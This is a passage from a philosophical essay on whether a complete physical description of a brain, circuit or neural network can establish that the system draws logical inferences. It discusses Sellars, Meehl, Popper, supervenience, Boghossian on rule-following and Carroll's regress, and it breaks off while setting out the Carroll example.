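# Identifying logical inference in physical and neural systems without semantic labels

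## Syllogisms, physical descriptions and the vocabulary of meaning

Logical inference is the drawing of a conclusion from premises. People ascribe it to themselves, to computers and lately to artificial neural networks, all of which are also physical things that obey physical laws. Philosophers have long asked how the logical and physical descriptions fit together. One version of the question is whether someone who knows every physical fact about a brain or a machine, but may not use words such as "means", "true" or "valid", could establish that it draws a syllogism. This version comes from an argument that philosophers associate with Wilfrid Sellars and the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wrote in the 1950s, when Sellars was also in dispute with Karl Popper about language and the mind.

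For a long time this was only a thought experiment. Engineers can now read every number inside a language model (a neural network that produces text), and many of them want to know whether the model reasons.

### The lamp box

A simple device makes the question easier to handle. A sealed box has two input wires, A and B, and one lamp. Each wire is at either 0 volts (low) or 5 volts (high), and the lamp lights only when both wires are high. Electrical engineers call this circuit an AND gate. Its owners use it for logic. They set wire A high when they accept "all S are M", and wire B high when they accept "all M are P". When the lamp lights, they write down "all S are P". If S stands for whales, M for mammals and P for animals, they write down "all whales are animals".

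They end up with a syllogism on paper, which in the modern, narrow sense is an argument that takes two premises about three terms to a conclusion about two of them. Aristotle's own word covered a much wider class of deductions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of his logic. This syllogism is called Barbara. According to The Logic Museum, medieval textbook writers gave the letter A to statements of the form "all X are Y" and made up names whose vowels spelled out the pattern, so three As became Barbara. The middle term, M, is the predicate of one premise and the subject of the other, and does not appear in the conclusion.

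Barbara is valid because no choice of terms for S, M and P makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Validity depends on an argument's form, so "All fish are birds, all birds are mammals, so all fish are mammals" is valid although every statement in it is false. "All cats are animals, all dogs are animals, so all cats are dogs" is invalid although both premises are true.

A dark lamp means only that these two premises do not justify writing down the conclusion. "All S are P" may still be true. For example, if the middle term is "fish", the premise "all whales are fish" is false, so wire A stays low and the lamp stays dark, even though all whales are animals.

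Implication also differs from inference. Implication is a relation between statements, with no date or cause, so the premises of Barbara imply its conclusion whether or not anyone thinks of them. Inference is something a thinker or system does at a particular time, well or badly. Someone can believe both premises for years without putting them together, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Popper (1953), in *Language and the Body-Mind Problem*, drew a similar distinction. He wrote that logical relations such as consistency do not belong to the physical world, but that realising a theory contradicts itself can lead a person to act, much as noticing a cat can. He took this as support for the view that mind and body interact. One can accept the distinction without taking a position on that view.

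It is also not obvious that every step from one thought to the next is an inference. *Inference and Meaning Passages*, a selection from Sellars, quotes a view on which the sentence "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" merely manifests a tendency to expect wet streets when it rains, unless it abbreviates a formally valid argument. The same doubt applies to the lamp box. Its owners certainly infer, but it is disputed whether the box does too or whether its lamp just lights when current flows.

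### Physical words and semantic words

A complete physical description of a system gives all its physical states and the laws they obey, using only the terms of physics or physiology. In a 1956 paper on emergence, Meehl and Sellars offered a test for which terms qualify. Something is physical in their narrow sense if it can be defined with the basic theoretical terms that would suffice to describe completely the actual states of the universe before life appeared. They distinguished this from a looser sense, in which anything with a place in space and time is physical, so something could be physical in the loose sense but not the narrow one. Requiring a description to be physical in the narrow sense therefore restricts its vocabulary, without presupposing that anything immaterial exists.

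Semantic vocabulary consists of words for meaning, reference, truth and validity. *A Note on Popper's Argument for Dualism* (Sellars, 1954) gives the examples "E is about x", "E means x" and "E is the name of x", where E is a linguistic expression. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* illustrates it with beliefs, which can be about tables or distant stars, whereas a table does not seem to be about anything.

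Most sentences about the box are easy to classify as physical or semantic. "Wire A is at 5 volts" is physical. So is "had wire B been low, the lamp would have stayed dark", because the laws of the circuit also cover cases that never occur. "Wire A means that all S are M" and "what the lit lamp expresses follows from what the wires express" are semantic.

Suppose the owners glue a paper label reading "all S are M" beside wire A. A complete physical description includes the shape of each letter and the chemistry of the ink, but not the fact that the ink forms a sentence. Or suppose the lamp fails to light when both wires are high. "A cracked joint interrupted the current" is a physical description. "The box made a mistake" is not, because a mistake is a departure from what the box should have shown, and that depends on what the wires mean.

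### Three claims

The *definability claim* is that semantic words cannot be defined in purely physical words. For the box, this means that no phrase about volts, amperes and seconds can define "means that all S are M". Sellars and Popper both accepted the claim for reference, though Popper thought it irrelevant to his own argument (*A Note on the Body-Mind Problem*, 1955). Sellars took a similar view of knowledge in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, where he called it "a radical mistake" to think that facts about knowing can be completely analysed into facts of other kinds.

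The *recognition claim* holds that someone who has only the physical description could not tell that the system infers. An engineer with the circuit diagram can predict whether the lamp will light, but according to the claim she could not tell whether the box was working through the syllogism Barbara or, say, checking that two doors were shut.

The *determination claim* is that the physical facts, whether or not anyone knows them, leave open whether the system infers and what it infers. Philosophers mostly discuss the denial of this claim, which they call supervenience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* defines one set of properties as supervening on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The article borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Teller, in which watches that leave an assembly line in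 exactly the same physical state all keep time equally well, because their make-up settles how well they keep it. Anyone who rejects the determination claim thinks the physical facts about a system settle its inferences in the same way.

The determination claim does not follow from the definability claim, as the word "good" illustrates. In 1952 the moral philosopher R. M. Hare argued that nobody can call St Francis a good man and also say that another man might have behaved in the same way in the same circumstances and differed only in not being good. On this view, the ordinary facts about a man fix whether he is good, but Hare denied that "good" could be defined in terms of those facts. If he was right on both counts, the descriptive facts fix where "good" applies even though descriptive words cannot define it, and the same might be true of "infers".

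Jaegwon Kim's argument threatens this combination. Three physical properties, each of which a thing either has or lacks, yield eight complete profiles (n properties yield 2ⁿ). If the physical properties fix goodness, then either everything with a given profile is good or nothing with it is. Joining the profiles of the good things with "or" therefore gives a description that applies to exactly the good things, which looks like a definition of goodness. With infinitely many properties the list may never end, and Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson, who had tried to keep determination apart from reduction, refused to admit infinite lists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a blanket refusal ad hoc and favors denying that combining properties with "and", "or" and "not" always produces a genuine property. Another objection is that even a finite list of this kind does not show what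 the things on it have in common.

Arithmetic provides a case that does not depend on anyone's moral philosophy. The facts about whole numbers settle which sentences of arithmetic are true, but Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out, by code number, exactly the true ones. Arithmetical truth therefore has Kim's endless list but no finite definition in that language. A theorem of Evert Beth's limits how far such cases extend. Suppose that no two models of a theory in ordinary first-order logic (situations in which the theory holds) agree on the physical sentences and differ on the semantic ones. Then, as the course notes *Naturalism Week 3 Overall Plan notes* explain, Beth proved that the semantic words can be explicitly defined in physical terms. So a philosopher who thinks that physics fixes meaning, but that semantic words cannot be defined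 in physical terms, has to deny that any first-order theory fixes meaning in this way.

A description can also determine a fact without enabling a reader to recognize it. David Lewis imagined a picture made of a grid of a million tiny spots, each light or dark. The spots determine the picture, and Lewis made the stronger claim that the picture reduces to them. But a clerk who received the spots as a million ones and zeros, without the width of the grid, would probably not see a picture. The clerk could try different widths, so this failure is a practical one, and the claim about recognition needs a stronger case to be philosophically interesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) makes the general point that one set of properties can supervene on another with logical necessity even if nobody can know this a priori, by reflection alone.

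It also matters how much of the world the description covers. In the same article, a forger copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last microphysical detail, but the copy is still not an El Greco. Popper had made a similar point with banknotes. A forged pound note is still forged even if the forgery is perfect, or if every trace of the forger's work has vanished and nobody can tell. These examples do not show that the physical facts leave anything open, because who painted a canvas or printed a note depends on earlier events, and a description that reached back far enough would include them. The determination claim is fairly easy to defend for a description that stops at the casing of the lamp box, but much harder to defend for one that includes the owners, their habits and the whole history of the device.

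The word "cannot" in "there cannot be a difference" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the laws of nature rule the difference out, or that no possible world contains it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone, even a dualist of Descartes's kind, accepts that minds depend on bodies in the first, weaker sense. The dispute is over the second, stronger sense. Someone could therefore accept the determination claim in one sense and reject it in the other.

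### Units, layers and attention heads

An artificial neural network is a great deal of arithmetic done in stages. Its smallest part is the unit, which holds a single number, its activation. To obtain that number a computer multiplies each of the unit's inputs x by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b, and applies a fixed function f to the total:

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

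A common choice of f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves other totals unchanged. One such unit can reproduce the lamp box's input-output behavior. If 1 stands for high voltage and 0 for low, a unit with both weights set to 1 and the constant set to −1 has an activation of 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 in the other three cases.

Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In practice, a training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them in small steps so that the outputs fit a large body of examples.

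Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The program cuts text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each position, which every layer updates. The units described above work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one. It uses these shares to take a weighted average of numbers derived from those positions, multiplies the result by further weights, and adds it to the current position's list. In the text "All whales are mammals. All mammals are animals. So all whales are", a head at the final word might give "animals" a share of 0.8 and spread the remaining 0.2 over everything else, so numbers from "animals" would dominate what it adds there. A layer usually has many heads, each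 with its own weights.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a neural network, since its weights and activations account for everything it does. Researchers can also measure and alter those quantities exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But they don't understand the higher-level principles behind the network's behaviour. This makes a neural network about as close as anyone has come to the situation in the thought experiment. The match is imperfect because a list of activations is the chip's voltages already read as numbers.

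In the lamp box each premise has its own wire, but networks are seldom arranged this way. In a distributed representation, each item is spread over many units, and each unit helps code many items. Four units are enough to illustrate this. Let each unit be on (1) or off (0), and let each statement correspond to a pattern with exactly two units on. There are six such patterns, one for each "all X are Y" statement that three different terms allow.

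| Statement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All S are M | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All M are P | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All S are P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All P are S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All M are S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All P are M | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With one unit per statement, four units could code only four statements. Using patterns instead means that no unit stands for anything by itself. Unit 1, for example, is on for three different statements. If the network holds both premises of Barbara at once by adding their patterns, all four units come on. But all four also come on for "all S are P" together with "all P are S", and for the remaining pair of statements. An observer who finds every unit on cannot tell from that state alone which two statements the network holds, and would have to look at how the state arose or at what later layers do with it.

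Real layers have thousands of units with graded activations, so patterns interfere with each other less than this, but they still overlap. Geiger and colleagues describe this overlap as typical when explaining a network by an algorithm. They extended the existing mathematics because it could not handle quantities made from overlapping sets of units.

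## The argument of Sellars and Meehl about what a complete physical description leaves unsaid

The dispute behind the argument began in 1953, when Popper tried to show that no causal theory in physical terms could account for human language. He took three functions of language from the psychologist Karl Bühler (expressing the speaker's inner state, signalling to a hearer and so prompting a response, and describing things) and added a fourth, arguing, or giving reasons for or against a view. Each function needs the ones before it. Someone who argues that whales are mammals also describes whales, may provoke a reply and shows something of her own state of mind, whereas a groan expresses pain without describing anything.

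He claimed that a physical theory could cover expressing and signalling but neither of the other two. An utterance counts as a description only if the speaker intends to speak about something, and two people could behave in exactly the same way even if only one of them had that intention.

### Thermometers and a cat called Mike

Popper's simplest example is a wall thermometer. Its reading could be called a description of the room, and some thermometers record their readings in writing. But people hold the maker responsible for the description, so Popper concluded that a thermometer is only an instrument for describing, like a pen. He then imagined a more impressive machine, with a lens and a voice, which says "cat" or "dog" when that animal comes into view. It can wait for someone to ask, and it sometimes complains of being tired. He was willing to grant his opponents a machine that met any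 behavioural specification. Someone who didn't know how it worked might well believe that it described things. But he thought that anyone who knew completely how it worked, how to copy it and who had designed it would see that it was no different in kind from the thermometer.

This argument seems to prove too much. If full knowledge of a mechanism shows that it doesn't describe anything, a neuroscientist with full knowledge of a human brain should conclude that its owner doesn't describe anything either. Popper avoided this conclusion by denying that the brain is a mechanism of that sort. He held that when a person acts because she has grasped an abstract relation, such as a contradiction, she starts a chain of physical events that has no sufficient physical cause. An engineer can predict the lamp box's lamp from its circuit diagram, but on Popper's view nobody could use physics alone to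 derive a person's hand movements as she writes down a conclusion she has just understood. This is a claim about what happens in brains, but Popper defended it by rejecting determinism and offered no measurements.

Popper thought his argument about names was stronger. Suppose a machine says "Mike" every time it sees a ginger cat. Popper wrote that the cat and the word are the two ends of this causal chain only because we interpret them that way. The chain starts before the cat appears, since the machine must already be ready to respond to it, and continues after the word, since the machine is in some state afterwards too. One could even count only the last part of the sound, "Ike", as the name. He inferred that naming is not a causal relation and that no causal model could realise it, and he extended this to logical relations. Since naming is the simplest descriptive use of words, he concluded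 that a causal physical theory of description or argument was impossible.

The point about the ends is good, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An insurance investigator who blames a warehouse fire on a frayed cable also picks two events out of a history that began earlier and continued later. Her interests guide the choice, but the cable still caused the fire. Popper needed to show that no physical relation, however complicated, could single out the cat as what "Mike" names, rather than the light from its fur or the machine's earlier state. Theories of what fixes meaning are attempts to specify such a relation. The example poses a hard problem for them but doesn't show that it has no solution.

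### Sellars on the job of semantic words

Sellars replied in 1954 with a two-page note. He agreed that nobody can define "E is about x" in causal and physical terms. But he thought Popper had also tacitly assumed that "E is about x" describes something in the way that "the moon is round" does, and he rejected that assumption. He conceded that if it were true, dualism would be right, because facts involving aboutness would form a separate domain of descriptive facts.

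Sellars invented a short exchange in which Jones says that we ought to fulfil our undertakings and Smith agrees that this is a fact. Smith could just as well have said that it was true. In this broad sense of "fact", facts about obligation differ from facts about the moon, and nobody can translate one kind into the other. But this would mean that the world contains two sorts of describable fact only if both vocabularies were used to describe, and "ought" has a different use.

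Sellars thought that semantic words also convey how people use one expression by using an equivalent one. The sentence "the German word 'Wal' means whale" mentions the word "Wal" and uses the word "whale", and an English speaker learns from it to treat "Wal" as she already treats "whale". Someone who had never learned to use "whale" would learn nothing from it. On this account, a person who explains that wire A of the lamp box means "all S are M" is telling the hearer to treat a high voltage on that wire as the hearer would treat the sentence, and is not reporting an extra property of the copper.

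In *Week 5 Notes*, the philosopher Robert Brandom (2025) connects this with what attracted Sellars to logical empiricism, a movement that tried to base philosophy on science and formal logic. Sellars valued it for combining naturalism with the recognition that we use language to state rules as well as to describe and explain.

If Sellars was right, a physical description can include every descriptive fact and still leave something unsaid. Similarly, a stenographer can make a complete transcript of a promise without writing that the speaker ought to keep it.

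The account has a weakness, though. "'Wal' means whale" would be wrong if German speakers used the word for sharks. Whether the sentence is right therefore depends on something about German speakers, and a person who learns it can predict much of what they will say. Sellars could answer that the sentence conveys this information without describing it. But there must still be facts about use, and if they are facts about what people do and are disposed to do, a sufficiently wide physical description would include them, which would count against the determination claim. If "use" means correct use under rules, we need to explain what it takes for a physical system to follow a rule.

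### Popper's answer

Popper replied in 1955 that he had never made the argument Sellars attacked. The premise that both vocabularies describe facts belonged to his opponents, who held that physics and psychology are two ways of talking about the same facts. He had only pointed out that their view fails once they admit that the two languages do not translate into each other. He had also reread his paper and found nothing in it about definability, which he considered nearly always irrelevant because people can legitimately use a term without defining it. To be safe, he withdrew any theory he might have based on definability.

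Popper even accepted most of what Sellars had said about the word "about". Statements of the form "E is about x" usually don't describe in the way that "the moon is round" does, although some do. For example, if someone asks what your last lecture was about and you answer "probability", you have described the lecture. Popper also agreed that undefinability does not establish dualism. He insisted that his own thesis concerned the possible scope of deductive physical theories.

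The two theses are closer than he allowed. If a set of statements never uses a certain word, then whatever it implies using that word, it also implies with any other word of the same grammatical kind in its place. So if the laws of the lamp box's circuit alone implied that the box infers, they would also imply that the box snores. A physical theory can reach a conclusion about inferring, describing or arguing only with a definition of the word or an additional law that contains it. Popper's thesis about scope therefore has to rule out both. If he rules out the additional laws only because they wouldn't be purely physical, the thesis is true but harmless, since in that sense there is no physical theory of marriage either. If he means that no such laws could hold, his only support is the cases of the thermometer and the cat.

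### Meehl and the causes of thinking

Paul Meehl was a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, where he founded the Minnesota Center for Philosophy of Science with Sellars and the philosopher Herbert Feigl. The university's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl* lists only one paper he wrote with Sellars, the 1956 paper on emergence. That paper discusses "raw feels", such as the felt quality of a pain. This section draws on its distinction between the loose and the narrow sense of "physical".

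Meehl continued the dispute with Popper in his own papers. In 1966 he published "The Compleat Autocerebroscopist", a thought experiment about Feigl's thesis that mental states are brain states. In 1970 he answered a lecture by Popper in "Psychological Determinism and Human Rationality", and in 1974 he and Feigl contributed "The Determinism-Freedom and Mind-Body Problems" to a volume on Popper's philosophy. The argument about syllogisms attributed to Sellars and Meehl is best treated as a reconstruction from such writings, which takes its account of semantic words from Sellars and its account of reasons as causes from Meehl.

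That second account is clearest in Meehl's *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), where he disagreed with philosophers who held that reasons cannot be causes. He left open where, if anywhere, an abstract valid argument exists. But he wrote that such things as stating a reason or thinking a syllogism "are spatiotemporal events in the world and can function as efficient causes." In the 1956 paper's terms, this makes thinking a syllogism physical in the loose sense, but it does not follow that anyone can define "syllogism" in words that are physical in the narrow sense.

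Meehl's example is a child doing a sum. Events in her eyes, brain and muscles lead from the question to the written answer, and her brain works as it does because adults rewarded her for following the rules of arithmetic. A psychologist can study all this and then ask, as a mathematician, whether the answer is right. The child gets the right answer because she has learned arithmetic, which is a fact about her nervous system. The correctness of the answer is not itself a cause of her writing it.

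Meehl also thought that rational causes were as natural as irrational ones. The argument "all whales are animals, no fish are whales, so no fish are animals" has true premises and a false conclusion. Logicians call the mistake an illicit major, because the conclusion covers all animals while the premise about whales and animals does not. If a colleague points this out and the speaker withdraws the argument, the criticism has changed what she does. Meehl's explanation was that both of them had taken a class in logic. Popper had seen a break in physical causation in his own example of a person who notices a contradiction. Meehl saw the effect of earlier teaching, and nothing in the example itself favours Popper's reading.

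### Ten neurons and a till

An example Meehl gave in 1989 bears on the separate question of whether an outsider could recognise reasoning from the physical facts. Information Philosopher's *Paul E. Meehl* reprints a long extract. Meehl was writing about free will and wanted to refute the idea that every action is either determined or a matter of pure chance, so applying his example to logic extends what he wrote.

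A clerk is alone with his employer's till. Taking the money requires ten component movements, and a separate "command neuron" can block each one. These neurons can fire only when the clerk's brain has activated his memories of moral teaching and his fear of jail. Quantum events at its synapses then give each neuron a probability of one half of firing. Yet in every case, either all ten fire and the clerk resists, or none fires and he steals.

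If the neurons were independent, the chance of all ten firing would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. The chance that all ten fire or all ten stay silent would be twice that, 1/512. If the clerk is tempted ten times in a year, the chance that the neurons agree every time would be (1/512)¹⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion billion. Meehl remarked that an observer from Saturn with no idea of ethics could see that something patterned was going on. She would not need to know what the neurons controlled.

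However, she would have learned little from the numbers except that the neurons are not independent. A blood clot in a vessel that supplied all ten would also silence them together, without any decision.

Meehl then changed the case so that six of the neurons activate parts of a complex action and four hold back movements that would interfere with it. On one occasion a physiologist records six neurons firing and four not firing. There are 10!/(6! × 4!) = 210 ways to choose six neurons out of ten, so the chance of exactly six firing is 210/1024, or about 21 per cent. This count gives no reason to suspect a pattern, since even the most likely result, an even split, has a chance of only about 25 per cent.

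The physiologist next finds out which muscles the neurons control and describes the resulting movement by what it achieves, such as stealing, apologising or speaking French. He discovers that if any one of the ten neurons had done the opposite, the clerk would have fumbled. Meehl compared this with genetics, where changing a single base in a gene can stop its protein from working. The firing was highly organised after all, but the physiologist could see this only once he had described the action by its result.

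Every particular arrangement of ten firing or silent neurons has the same chance, 1/1024, including the one in which all ten fire. Unanimity stands out because anyone can describe it briefly without knowing what the neurons do. A particular 6:4 arrangement stands out only to someone who already knows which arrangements accomplish something, and the observer from Saturn doesn't know this despite having all the data.

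The length of the list also matters, because a longer list makes a chance match more likely. Suppose 20 of the 1024 arrangements produce some recognisable act. A random arrangement then has about a 2 per cent chance of looking purposeful, so finding one that does is fairly good evidence of organisation. If an imaginative observer recognises acts in 200 of the arrangements, the chance rises to nearly 20 per cent and the evidence is almost worthless.

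Meehl noticed that the words needed for the list vary from case to case. If a rat's movements would have pressed a lever, but one muscle goes wrong and the lever stays up, an observer needs no social or ethical ideas to see that the sequence failed. "The lever went down" is an ordinary physical statement. "He stole the money" is different because it depends on who owned the money.

The example applies to logic if we replace the clerk with a student who has just read "all whales are mammals" and "all mammals are animals". Ten neurons control her writing hand. One arrangement of them produces "all whales are animals", another produces "all animals are whales", and most produce a scrawl. An observer who can tell writing from scrawl can set aside most of the arrangements, but the observer needs logic to see that the premises support the first sentence and not the second.

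But this holds only while she watches a single occasion. If she watches a hundred, with different terms each time, she will notice that the hand always copies the second word of the first line and the last word of the second line, with "all" and "are" in their usual places. That is the syllogism Barbara, stated as a rule about shapes. She can find the rule, test it and use it to predict the next line without using semantic words. However, she cannot state in her vocabulary that the rule never leads from true sentences to a false one.

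### The argument step by step

With these materials the reconstruction runs as follows.

1. A complete physical description of a system contains no semantic words.
2. Nobody can define semantic words in the words that the description does contain.
3. So nobody can deduce from the description alone that the system drew a syllogism.
4. So a reader who has only the description cannot tell that it did.
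5. So the description leaves something out.

The opening line is a stipulation about vocabulary and supports none of the three claims. Physicists use the word "true" to assess a theory, not to name a quantity in it. This is the reply to an opponent who calls the stipulation arbitrary because physicists use mathematics and the word "true" all the time.

The line about definitions is the definability claim, which Sellars and Popper accepted in the case of reference but did not prove. Herbert Feigl wrote in 1958 that intelligence, unlike sentience, is clearly definable in physical terms, in one of his senses of "physical". If inferring is part of intelligence, his view conflicts with the claim. A critic might also try to define "valid" as "what competent reasoners accept". Meehl cites a 1976 study by Mahoney and Kimper that makes this definition awkward, because 39 per cent of physicists and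 67 per cent of biologists failed to recognise the pattern "if p then q; not q; so not p" as valid. The critic could reply that those scientists were not competent reasoners, but would then have to explain "competent" without mentioning validity.

As the example of "good" illustrated, a philosopher can grant the definability claim in full and still reject the determination claim. Meehl's remarks about other sciences fit this position, although he was discussing theories in general, not meaning. He noted that the laws of chemistry and physics do not strictly yield everything geneticists know about cell division, but no biologist would accept a theory in which cells divide by means of tiny silver wires. The lower science restricts the higher one without supplying its concepts. He also pointed out that a lawful connection doesn't make two concepts the same. The volume of a gas at constant pressure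 is proportional to its temperature, but "volume" doesn't mean "temperature".

Unless someone adds a law, the third line, about deduction, follows from the second by the reasoning about the box that snores, but it shows rather little. Nobody can deduce from a purely physical description that two people are married or that a piece of paper is a banknote, and this does not make marriage or money mysterious. Scientists usually work by proposing a hypothesis and seeing how well it accounts for the data, not by deducing what they want to know from a description.

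This is why the fourth line, the recognition claim, doesn't follow from the third. Its truth depends on whether the reader, who has only physical data, may also use the concepts of meaning and validity. If she may, she is like an archaeologist with an undeciphered script, who can guess, perhaps correctly, that the marks are premises and conclusions. Meehl's physiologist is in this position, and he does see the organisation in the 6:4 split. If she lacks the concepts as well, she is like the observer from Saturn and cannot even form the thought that the system infers. The recognition claim is then true almost by definition, but more because of what the observer lacks than because of anything about the system. An argument for this strict version doesn't establish the more interesting one, in which the reader has the concepts.

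The last line is the most ambiguous. A description may leave out a word without leaving out anything else, which was Sellars's position on semantic talk. To support the determination claim, the line would have to mean that two systems could be physically identical while only one of them made inferences. None of the earlier lines implies this, because they concern what people can define, deduce or recognise rather than what the facts are.

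Feigl and Meehl drew a similar distinction in 1974, in their argument with Popper about determinism. As quoted on Information Philosopher, they reasoned that a "World Formula" would let a superhuman intelligence predict everything only if the basic laws are deterministic, the state of the world can be measured completely and exactly, and the calculations are feasible. If the idea of such a formula leads to absurd results, at least one of these assumptions is false, but it need not be determinism. Feigl and Meehl thought there were excellent reasons to reject the other two. Similarly, even if no observer could work out from the physical facts which inference a system is making, those facts might still determine it.

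Popper would have read the last line in another way, as the claim that the description leaves out a cause. The best reply is Meehl's example of a child doing a sum. When her teacher calls the answer correct, the teacher isn't adding another event to those that moved the pencil. A causal account can therefore include every cause and still leave out whether an inference is valid.

Still, Meehl thought that a purely physical or behavioural account of reasoning would be gravely defective. He meant that it would fail as an explanation, which does not amount to agreeing with Popper. One of his examples is a rat that gets a food pellet after every 192 presses of a lever. Rats can live on this schedule if the experimenter raises the number of presses gradually. If the experimenter moves a rat to it suddenly, the rat will stop pressing and may starve, although it would have gained more energy than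 it spent by continuing. Explaining the death requires comparing the rat's habits with the rule built into the apparatus. This takes some probability theory but no semantic words, so the example supports less than Meehl wanted.

Meehl's other example is closer to the case of logic. An economist finds that companies tend to go bankrupt when the chief executive drinks or the chairman is going through a painful divorce. Customers know nothing about the divorce, so the statistics are baffling until someone adds that such troubles lead to irrational decisions. Irrationality explains both findings, along with others that nobody has collected yet. A physicist who tracked every particle in the boardroom could have identified every cause and predicted the bankruptcy, but she would have had no way to express what the drinking executive and the divorcing chairman had in common. Meehl thought that anyone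 who describes scientists without mentioning logic has the same difficulty, because scientists follow rules of reasoning and often cite them.

A defender of the purely physical account could answer that this is a matter of convenience, and that a being with unlimited patience would not need the word "irrational". Meehl's examples do not settle the old question of whether explanation depends in this way on the limits of the person who wants it.

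### The charge that materialism defeats itself

Popper also made a more aggressive argument, in a parenthesis in the 1953 paper and again in later work. He called materialism and related views self-defeating because their arguments unintentionally establish that there are no arguments. Still, in *Materialism Criticized*, a later chapter, he granted that materialism has a natural appeal, since matter existed before minds and the body evolved before the mind. According to *Hayek, Popper, and the Causal Theory of the Mind* (2012), even some philosophers who reject dualism have come to see his reasons as a serious difficulty for materialism.

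The charge rests on the four functions of language. If a physical theory covers only expressing and signalling, and that theory is the whole truth, then nobody ever argues, and the words a materialist offers as arguments for materialism only express the speaker's state and trigger responses in listeners. Anyone who treats those words as arguments has therefore already assumed that materialism is false.

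Popper thought the materialist could either ignore the difference between arguing and expressing or claim that arguing is "nothing but" a special case of expressing and signalling. Sellars and Meehl offer a third option, that the same event can be both a physical process in a brain and a step in an argument. The word "argument" can be indispensable for assessing the event even though it names no additional ingredient. On this view, the absence of the word "argument" from physical theory doesn't show that there are no arguments, just as the absence of the word "marriage" doesn't show that there are no marriages.

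A harder version of the worry is why I should trust that a conclusion follows if physical laws produced my belief in it. Meehl believed that his 1970 paper refuted Popper's claim that strict determinism and rationality are incompatible. His later discussion of the schoolchild and the logic class suggests that physical causes don't undermine reasoning if they include training that made the brain respond differently to good and bad arguments. The lamp box is a limited precedent, since the laws of electricity make its lamp light in just the right cases. How well the training works is an empirical question, and the mistakes physicists and biologists made with a basic valid pattern suggest that it works unevenly.

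This answer can't supply the standard by which some arguments count as good. A causal history can explain why a person accepts a good argument, but it would explain her acceptance of a fallacy equally well. Someone who allows only physical vocabulary, in every context and for every purpose, has no words for saying which acceptance is correct, so Popper's charge has force against that person. She can't even call her physical description true, because "true" is not part of the physical vocabulary.

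## What separates inferring from one state causing another

Training alone cannot distinguish a person who draws a conclusion from an object that reliably ends up in the right state. Meehl explained good reasoning by training, since a class in logic can change a person's brain so that the person accepts valid arguments and rejects fallacies. But a piano tuner also adjusts strings until they respond correctly, and nobody thinks that the piano reasons.

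One belief can cause another without the person inferring the second from the first. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline and believes that he sees her. The belief makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helped cause his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer one from the other.

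This chain runs through a cup of coffee, but Boghossian's own example suggests that a more direct connection would not be enough for inference. Whenever a certain depressive thinks "I am having so much fun", he goes straight on to think "yet there is so much suffering in the world". He still isn't treating his fun as evidence of suffering.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

A system *conforms* to a rule when the rule allows every step the system takes. It is *built or trained to conform* when a maker, a teacher or natural selection gave it its structure because that structure tends to produce steps the rule allows. It *follows* the rule when it takes a step because the rule calls for that step.

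Boghossian's example of a rule is to answer any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. Suppose three office workers all reply within a minute, so their outboxes look the same. One replies because she is bored, so she merely conforms to the rule. Another has a boss who praised fast replies until they became a habit, so he is trained to conform. The third has adopted the rule as a policy and replies because of it.

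Suppose a child sets up a row of dominoes, and an onlooker labels the first one "it rained last night" and the last one "the streets are wet". The last domino falls whenever the first does, so the row conforms to a rule that allows one to infer wet streets from rain. But the rule had nothing to do with how the child arranged the dominoes, because she only wanted to hear them clatter.

The lamp box is different because its makers wired it to light only when both wires are high, and its owners chose it because that suits Barbara. A pocket calculator is an even clearer case, because engineers designed it to add, tested the chips and threw away those that gave wrong sums. If a joint cracks and the calculator shows 7 for 2 + 3, it no longer follows the rules of addition, but engineers still built it to follow them, which is why the owner can ask for a refund.

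Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, excludes machines such as calculators because people hold a machine's designers or users responsible for bad reasoning, not the machine. He says openly that he is stipulating which kind of inference interests him, the kind that reflects on the rationality of whoever performs it, so the exclusion reflects his choice of topic rather than a finding about calculators.

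People usually conform to simple rules of logic and have had some training in them. They also seem to follow these rules, most obviously when they check an argument against a rule they learned. Quick inferences are harder cases. In Boghossian's main example, someone wakes up, remembers that it rained, and knows that if it rained, the streets are wet. She concludes that the streets are wet and chooses her shoes accordingly. She is aware of the premises and the conclusion, but she doesn't consult a rule.

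We can describe a system as conforming to a rule without using semantic words if the rule is about voltages or shapes. We can also describe it as built to conform, because testing chips and throwing some away are physical events that a description would include if it covered manufacturing. It is harder to describe a system as following a rule in this way, because nobody has a clear account of what it is for a rule to be the reason for a step.

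### Carroll's regress

One suggestion is that a person who follows a rule of inference accepts the rule as true, along with her premises. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows the problem with this view. The dialogue received no replies in his lifetime (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017), but philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes a small argument from Euclid:

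- (A) If two things both equal a third, they equal each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle both equal a third length.
- (Z) Those two sides equal each other.

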